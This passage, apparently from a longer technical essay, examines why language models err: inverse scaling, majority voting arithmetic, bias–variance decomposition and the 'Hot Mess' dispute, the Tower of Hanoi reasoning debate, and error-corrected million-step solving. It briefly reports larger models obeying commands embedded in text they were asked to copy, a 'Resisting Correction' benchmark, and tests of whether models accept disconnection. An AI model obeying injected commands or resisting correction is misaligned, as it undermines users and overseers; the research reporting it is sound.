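Small models can also learn to handle negation from better training material. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports results for small models given extra training on negation. Llama 3.2-1B rose from 38% to 45% on NeQA. The paper presents this as beating a model six times larger that had scored 44%, but guessing would have given 50%, so the small model may only have become less consistently wrong. The stronger result is that the best 3-billion-parameter model reached 73%, slightly above the 71% davinci-v3 scored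 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A model of that size can evidently handle a fair amount of negation, but the ordinary version lacked the training to do so.

A falling curve is an even less reliable guide to how larger models will perform. If testing had stopped at PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model, NeQA and Sig Figs would have looked like tasks that only get worse with scale. Some trends also reverse from better to worse. On Prompt Injection, models first improved with scale as they learned to copy the sentence, then got worse as they began to follow the command inside it. Some of the worst results came from GPT-3 and Anthropic models that had extra training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. On Resisting Correction, the accuracy of the largest Anthropic model changed direction more than once in a single training run. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody can yet predict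 the scale at which a given trend will reverse.

An experimenter who suspects that a model is too small can train it further on the missing skill without adding parameters. If the error goes away, size was not the obstacle. If it stays, the model may be too small, or the extra training may have been the wrong kind. The next step is to give a larger model the same training and see whether it succeeds.

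## Do more samples remove the error?

When we take more samples instead of testing a larger model, the network stays the same, so differences in training can't explain a change in accuracy. Self-consistency samples several answers and returns the most common one. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method and found substantial gains over greedy decoding.

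The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers. Suppose each sample is right with probability q, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when at least three samples are, which has probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If a model is right 60% of the time per sample (q = 0.6), a majority vote over five independent samples is right 68% of the time. If q = 0.4, the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. With 25 samples, the vote is right 85% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. More samples make the vote more likely to select the model's more frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right.

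When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, so the result depends on how the wrong answers are spread. For the model that is right 40% of the time, a vote of five is still right 32% of the time if all the wrong answers are the same. If no two wrong answers match and ties are broken at random, the vote is right 71% of the time.

When voting reliably corrects an error, the right answer was already the model's most common one. The model can therefore do the task, and the errors the vote removed were lapses. A failed vote is harder to interpret, because the model may never produce the right answer, or may produce it almost as often as the wrong answer that wins.

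### Votes that help and then hurt

On a benchmark, the success rate q differs from question to question, and the average can behave in ways that no single question does. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, a single-author preprint, works out the theory for questions with two answers. Going from 2n + 1 samples to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on a question by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

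where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two extra samples matter only when the vote is as close as it can be, because only then can they overturn it. The factor 2q − 1 sets the direction. It is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below, so accuracy on any one question only ever rises or only ever falls.

Average accuracy over many questions can still rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of the questions have q = 0.8 and 40% have q = 0.3. The table gives the percentage of majority votes that are correct.

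| Samples | Questions with q = 0.8 | Questions with q = 0.3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 21.6 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 16.3 | 63.0 |
| 9 | 98.0 | 9.9 | 62.8 |
| 25 | over 99.9 | 1.7 | 60.7 |

Accuracy on the q = 0.8 questions rises quickly until there is little left to gain. The other questions have q closer to one half, so their accuracy keeps falling for longer and eventually erases the gain. Liu reports that in 2024 Chen and colleagues observed a curve of this shape in GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions, which first rose and then fell with more votes.

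Liu also proves that eight samples per question, on enough questions, determine the average accuracy of votes of up to eight samples but not, in general, of larger votes. So an experimenter who sees accuracy rise up to eight samples can't assume that it will keep rising with more.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe the difference between scattered and repeated errors by splitting the total error in two:

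error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the truth, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. For a two-option question, we can write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). A model that is right 60% of the time then has an average answer of (0.6, 0.4). Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Its variance, the average squared distance of its answers from (0.6, 0.4), is 0.48. Its total error is the sum of the two, 0.80.

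Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how models fail. They keep one trained model and measure how much its answers change between attempts at the same question, whereas the textbook version measures how much predictions change when someone retrains the model. They define *error-incoherence* as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error, which in the example is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and 1 means its errors come entirely from variation around a correct average.

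Error-incoherence differs from incoherence, which is the conflict among a model's own answers. It is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. In the two-option example, the variance is 2q(1 − q) and the error is 2(1 − q), so the ratio is q. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.99 on a question that a model gets right 99% of the time, and near 0 on one that it nearly always gets wrong.

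For multiple-choice questions, the main measure in the study replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the model's distribution over the options on one attempt, and f̄ is a geometric average of f over all attempts, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Squared distance gave similar patterns.

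If an experimenter averages E independent attempts, the error becomes

error = bias² + variance / E

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA and averaged up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples averaged, and the bias stayed the same. This result follows from the mathematics of averaging, so it provides little information about the model.

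Unlike an average, a vote discards the minority answers. If a model is right 40% of the time on a two-option question, its squared bias is 0.72 and its variance is 0.48. A vote among very many samples gives the same wrong answer every time, which removes the variance but raises the squared bias to 2.

### How errors change with length and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They used GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, real programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a problem's automatic tests each attempt passed. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set. Some of the measured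 variance therefore comes from the models' sensitivity to the examples, and taking more samples from a single prompt would not remove that sensitivity.

The clearest result is that every model, on every task, had higher error-incoherence on questions it reasoned about for longer. Hard questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

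Qwen3 models with more parameters made fewer errors in every difficulty group of MMLU. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error there.

The researchers also trained small transformers, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely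 to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherent" and the ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as coherent. RobertM also disputes the paper's emphasis on model size, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as size increased on four of the five groups of questions.

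A member of the paper's team replied that the term had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its senior researchers, revised the accompanying blog post but defended the paper's claims. He argues that two of its three settings show a robust rise with intelligence. Those two are the small-network experiment and a survey in which a few people ranked animals, institutions, humans and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Neither measured the errors of a working language model.

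The within-question comparison has a different weakness. It shows a solid correlation between length and scatter, but not that reasoning for longer causes the scatter. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that short arguments may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while long arguments can lead to more of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

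### Errors that every sample repeats

Voting can't help when all the samples are wrong in the same way. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

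The repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of the total, which fits the trend Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions. But 15 identical samples don't prove that the model can't give another answer. If the right answer had a 5% chance on each attempt, all 15 samples would miss it 46% of the time.

Errors that a model repeats across samples are also hard to detect. A common method samples several answers and treats disagreement as a warning. For Llama 3.1-8B on the science questions, this method ranked an error that varied across samples as more suspect than a right answer 88% of the time. For repeated errors, the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on the model's internal activity reached 79% on repeated errors, compared with 92% on varying ones.

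Tan and colleagues found that these errors are mostly specific to particular models. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The questions are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although the Llama model is also five times larger and may know more. The paper does not identify the cause but mentions common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility.

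Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether a model's fixed preferences among wrong answers are enough to explain why it repeats them. They used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent samples at those rates. They compared the agreement among the simulated wrong answers with the agreement in a different run. For five openly available models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question part of GPQA, and 59–78% on the AIME.

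The remainder may come from how other people collected the GPT-4.1 data. Members of a graduate course submitted the runs separately, and the files do not record the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, the simulation more than accounted for the remainder on the AIME. Drawing more samples gives a more precise measurement of a model's preference without showing why the model has it.

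On hard science questions, the model's preferred answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), another single-author preprint, sampled two small models 64 times per question on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because many of the losses are small. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time can lose only 5 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60.

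High agreement among samples did not identify the questions on which voting was reliable. Where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, the latter hardly better than guessing among four options. A workshop accepted the first version of this work, which included the voting results.

A later version, which reviewers have not seen, adds that the Qwen samples diverged during the reasoning, which had settled the answer before the model wrote it. When a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next-best letter. The model's confidence in the final letter therefore doesn't show which of its attempts to trust.

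### Switching reasoning on and off

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), also a single-author preprint, tests whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more varied or more alike. It uses two Qwen3 models that let users switch reasoning on and off. Comparing each model with itself avoids the training differences that usually exist between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

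Althoubi measures repetition with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

with the sum running over the different wrong answers. If six samples are wrong, four of them agree and the other two are each different, C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. The index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on.

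| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (school competition) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so the remaining errors might come from problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems. The ten original comparisons cover only two models from one family, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent experiments. The two modes use identical parameters, but Qwen's developers trained them to behave differently, so switching modes changes more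 than the amount of computation.

More repetition should make voting less useful, but reasoning also left fewer problems on which the result of a vote was in doubt. Althoubi found that the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right averaged 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it. On the remaining problems, nearly every vote confirms a right answer. These percentages include problems on which no sample was right, which voting cannot fix. Across eight models from three families, the two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, and voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

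These results are compatible with the finding that errors scatter more when models reason for longer, because the studies make different comparisons. Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning and looks only at wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues compare long attempts with short ones and also count switches between right and wrong answers. A model can settle on one wrong answer when it reasons and still be more erratic on its longer attempts. Forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point is a separate case, and it spread the answers out in experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

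### Does variance mean a resource limit?

Averaging over more samples removes variance and requires only more computation, but variance does not always come from a resource limit, and bias does not always come from a defect in the model.

Missing knowledge can produce variance. Suppose a four-option question concerns a fact that never appeared in the training text, and the model picks each option a quarter of the time. Its error is 1.5 by the squared measure, and half of that is variance. Averaging many samples removes the variance, but the average is still 25% for each option. A vote is also right a quarter of the time, however many samples it uses, because none of the samples contains the fact.

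The same ignorance can also appear as pure bias. If the model reports a probability of 25% for every option on every attempt, its answers never vary, and its whole error of 0.75 is bias. The answer format has changed how the error divides between bias and variance without changing what the model knows. This matters for the GPQA results because Hägele and colleagues mainly asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for probabilities instead of a single choice.

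Guessing is common on real tests. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but Althoubi estimates that it knew the answers to only 18% and got more than half of its correct answers by luck. The estimate assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all four options, so it doesn't account for cases where the model can rule out one option and guesses among the rest.

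Sampling settings also affect the split. When Qwen 2.5-32B miscounted lists of eleven items, switching from random sampling to greedy decoding would have removed the variance without changing the network.

A shortage of computation, on the other hand, can produce the same wrong answer every time. A network too shallow to follow 1,000 swaps of five cups in a single pass might always answer with the starting arrangement. Every sample would agree, so all the error would be bias and a vote would change nothing. But the cause would be a limit on sequential steps, which the network could overcome by writing down the arrangement after each swap. Another network with the same limit might guess at random, in which case half of its error would be variance.

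Small networks trained by Hägele and colleagues provide some evidence of this. The smallest ones stopped following the path after a certain number of steps and then stalled, which reduced their variance, while larger networks got closer to the target. The evidence is indirect because the researchers trained each network separately and measured variance across starting points instead of repeated samples. RobertM makes the related point that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias towards a wrong goal.

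Huginn, the experimental model that can repeat some of its layers, gives a cleaner example. After only a few repetitions, it favoured the wrong answer about the mason jars, and drawing more samples at that point would not have changed this. More repetitions led it to favour the right answer.

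## Does splitting the task remove the error?

Voting on whole answers works only if the model sometimes produces a right one. On a long task it may almost never do so, even if it handles each step well, because a single wrong step can spoil the result. If a model gets each of m steps right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all of them right is

P = pᵐ

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99%, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task the model completes half the time has roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. Accuracy can therefore collapse on longer tasks even when the model's method is correct.

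Splitting a task gives each call to the model a smaller job, as when a model spells out a word before counting its letters. But splitting alone does not reduce the number of steps that have to be right. If a thousand separate calls are each 99.9% accurate, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. The larger benefit is that someone can check or repeat each step before the next one builds on it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

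The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. The table gives the percentage chance of a perfect solution for three levels of accuracy per move.

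| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01 | 1.7 | 66 |

On a plot of success against the number of disks, even a constant error rate looks like a cliff.

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers gradually increased the size of each puzzle and compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with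 and without its thinking mode. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each size.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, with most of their token budget unused. This drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The experiment does not show whether using the rest of the budget would have helped.

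Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. The Tower of Hanoi result supports this conclusion better than the Checkers Jumping result does. The algorithm for Checkers Jumping tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for a solution.

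*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections. The first is that models abbreviate long lists on purpose. In someone else's replication, a model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The second is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the study counted those cases as failures. The third is that several models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

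The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases in a revised version. But most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The programs are evidence that the models know the method, but writing a program takes far less work than carrying out the method, because a computer makes the moves. This program is also a standard exercise that the models have probably seen many times.

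Output length explains less than the critics claimed. The collapse began at seven or eight disks, where a full solution takes at most about 2,550 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, even a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates 8 tokens per move, which puts the limit at about 13 disks. That is well above where the collapse began, though the paper says it matches the reported failures. Lawsen acknowledges the gap between the collapse and the limit, and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge their own limits.

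Shojaee and colleagues replied by looking at where the first wrong move occurred. With ten disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40 or 50 of 255. A list that merely stops early contains no wrong move, so neither a token limit nor deliberate abbreviation explains these failures.

Compounding accounts for them fairly well. If a model gets 1% of its moves wrong, its first error comes on average at move 100, and it completes 255 moves only 8% of the time. Khan and colleagues point out that the Apple study never compared its results with such a baseline. In one of the study's figures, DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so a constant error rate predicts a success rate of roughly 0.182² ≈ 3%, or less than one success in 25 attempts.

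The Apple team also repeated the test on R1 with greedy decoding, and the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause of the collapse, but a model can also make occasional errors under greedy decoding, and those compound in the same way.

The failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by compounding. With three pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule by about the fourth of the 11 moves. An error rate that high suggests the model had no working method for the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web and that the model had therefore seen few examples.

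### Shorter answers, feedback and tools

Several teams removed one demand at a time to find out which causes the failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per request, so no single answer was long. Each request started where the previous one had ended. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

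This confirms that output length is not the whole problem. It doesn't show whether the rest comes from a faulty method or from compounding errors, because nobody corrected the moves between requests and the model still needed 255 good moves in a row. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

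Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases of River Crossing. Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer moves. A boat for four makes the puzzle repetitive, since one pair can keep ferrying the others across. The model could evidently write out many correct moves when each one was easy to find.

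In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi without requiring them to keep track of the disks. The models made one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They returned to earlier positions and then repeated the moves they had made there, even though the prompt included all their previous moves.

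The formula pᵐ can't explain these failures, because a solver can undo any legal move in the Tower of Hanoi, so one mistake does not ruin the attempt. The looping suggests a poor procedure for choosing moves, which makes it better evidence of a genuine reasoning error than the original collapse. The evidence is still limited, because Su and colleagues ran each test once and gave the tool only to models that do not reason before they answer. The models may have done better in a single pass because they could recite a memorised solution.

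Khan and colleagues let two OpenAI models write and run Python code on River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, devised a plausible pattern and submitted an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini simulated its first plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. Without tools, the same model had sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. The code gave the model a reliable way to carry out and check a plan, which it had lacked without tools. Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools because they want to measure how well the model itself carries out the steps.

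### A million steps without an error

None of these experiments corrected mistakes as they happened. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that did. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that by default does not write reasoning tokens before its answer, though it did work through each move in its reply.

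Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software drew several replies for each step and stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It threw away any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens.

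For a step with one right answer and one rival wrong answer, the vote succeeds with probability

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Changing every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The probabilities of the two sequences differ only in the factor from the k extra votes, so the odds in favour of the right answer are pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ.

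With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds against the right answer are (0.001 / 0.999)³, or about one in a billion. The table shows how the margin affects the whole task.

| Margin k | Chance of an error per step | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of k = 3 votes, and their model's error rate on replies of normal length was about one in a thousand. At that rate, a vote needs only slightly more than three replies on average. A less accurate model would also work with a larger margin. At 90% accuracy per step, a margin of eight votes gives a 98% chance of a perfect solution.

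Splitting the task makes this correction practical. A call that covered m moves would get them all right with probability only pᵐ, and Meyerson and colleagues show that the compute needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with m.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most common one at every step. These assumptions mostly held. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled steps, the model never made an error on the same step twice. During the full solution, however, one step needed 18 votes. Two sample replies that lost that vote had both mistaken the bottom disk of the same peg for the top one.

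Meyerson and colleagues also put a strategy in every prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move with another disk. People chose this rule and the size of each step, and ordinary software stored the position and passed it on. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a small model can reliably follow a simple rule when software catches its slips, but it did not test whether the model could find the rule, divide the task or keep track of it over a million moves on its own.

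The result doesn't settle the dispute over the Apple study either. Shojaee and colleagues had supplied a recursive algorithm, which is harder to follow because the solver has to keep track of unfinished subtasks nested inside one another. Meyerson and colleagues used a simpler rule, a short prompt, a vote and a different model, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, they also let GPT-4.1-mini choose how to split the problems. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, a first sign that a model can sometimes split a problem itself.

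### Errors that feed on earlier errors

When a model writes a long solution in one response, its earlier mistakes become part of the input for later steps. According to *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argued that this helps explain the collapse on long puzzles. On this view, a model is more likely to err once its own errors are in the text, an effect called self-conditioning.

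Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step until its first error and a 5% chance afterwards. Over 1,000 steps it makes 19 errors on average, while a model with a constant rate of 0.1% makes one. Yet both have a 37% chance of a perfect run, because they differ only after the first error. A test that counts only perfect solutions therefore can't detect self-conditioning, so an experimenter has to score individual steps.

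Pushkin and Abbé found the reverse effect when they asked models for eight Checkers Jumping moves at once. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, its accuracy stayed high over the other seven. The effect was weaker in o4-mini. Easy positions, rather than the model reading its own work, may explain part of this. A model is more likely to get the first move right from an easy position, and the next few moves may be easy too. A cleaner test would insert wrong steps into the history and leave the position unchanged.

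When a model makes an error because of self-conditioning, it could do the same step correctly from a clean prompt, so the error is not caused by a shortage of computation. Giving each step its own prompt keeps earlier mistakes out of the context. In tests by Pushkin and Abbé, one move per call generally worked better than letting a model make as many moves as it could before restarting with a fresh prompt. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles.

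### Steps that fail in isolation

If a mistake has already changed the position, a fresh prompt cannot undo it, because the next call starts from the wrong board with no record of how it got there. Voting protects against this only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, and Pushkin and Abbé found that in Checkers Jumping it often is not.

With n checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé put the best strategy in the prompt and sampled each step 50 times. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few steps, o4-mini from n = 12 and GPT-5.2 at n = 15 were wrong more than half the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks.

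A single hard step of this kind is enough to make the voting system fail. If p = 0.4 and there is one rival answer, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when the required margin is three votes, and a 2% chance when it is ten. For n = 12, o4-mini never finished the puzzle with one sample per step and finished it 16% of the time with voting. For n = 13, it failed every time even with voting.

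The model usually chose the right move on these steps but wrote down the new board incorrectly. In the examples Pushkin and Abbé give, o4-mini dropped a red checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 added a blue checker to a long row of blue ones. The hard steps also differed between models, so the puzzle alone does not determine which steps are hard.

Their method, LEAD, makes the steps larger again where the model's predictions disagree. It first takes several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it asks the model for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then holds a vote on the next move. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% for n = 12 and from 0% to 76% for n = 13. For n = 13, it used about 7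 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated steps.

The improvement came mainly from combining predictions that started at different positions. For example, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step for n = 15 right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The model could do the step, and the difficulty came from where the experimenters had cut the task.

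LEAD still fails when all the first predictions are the same wrong answer. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 predictions per step to make this unlikely. They ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini only at low reasoning effort, so a larger reasoning budget might correct some of the miscopied boards without any lookahead. Numbering the checkers might also help, because all the checkers of one colour look the same in the text, while each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this change but have not yet tested it.

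## Incoherent probabilities and preferences

Most of the tests so far depend on knowing the right answer, but a tester can measure incoherence without it, even in forecasts for 2028 that nobody can check yet.

### Checks that need no answer key

Each check is a rule that several answers must satisfy together. In the table, P(A given Z) is the probability of A if Z is true.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
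|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.3 for A, 0.4 for A and B |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(Z) P(A given Z) + P(not Z) P(A given not Z) | 0.5 for A, but 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Monotonicity | A better version of A beats B at least as often as A does | A beats B 50% of the time, the better version 40% |

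One way to measure a violation is to bet against it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. By its own figures, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and for a similar ticket on the Republicans. It pays $1.20 for both tickets, at most one of them pays out, and it loses at least 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula for the forecaster's payoff:

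payoff = Σ sⱼ(1ⱼ − qⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the stake on event j, qⱼ is the forecaster's probability for it, and 1ⱼ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes the total negative whatever happens.

Doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so the loss measures the size of a violation only if something limits the bets. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market quoting the model's probabilities. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

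V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second, because a small change in probability near 0 or 1 changes the odds by a large factor.

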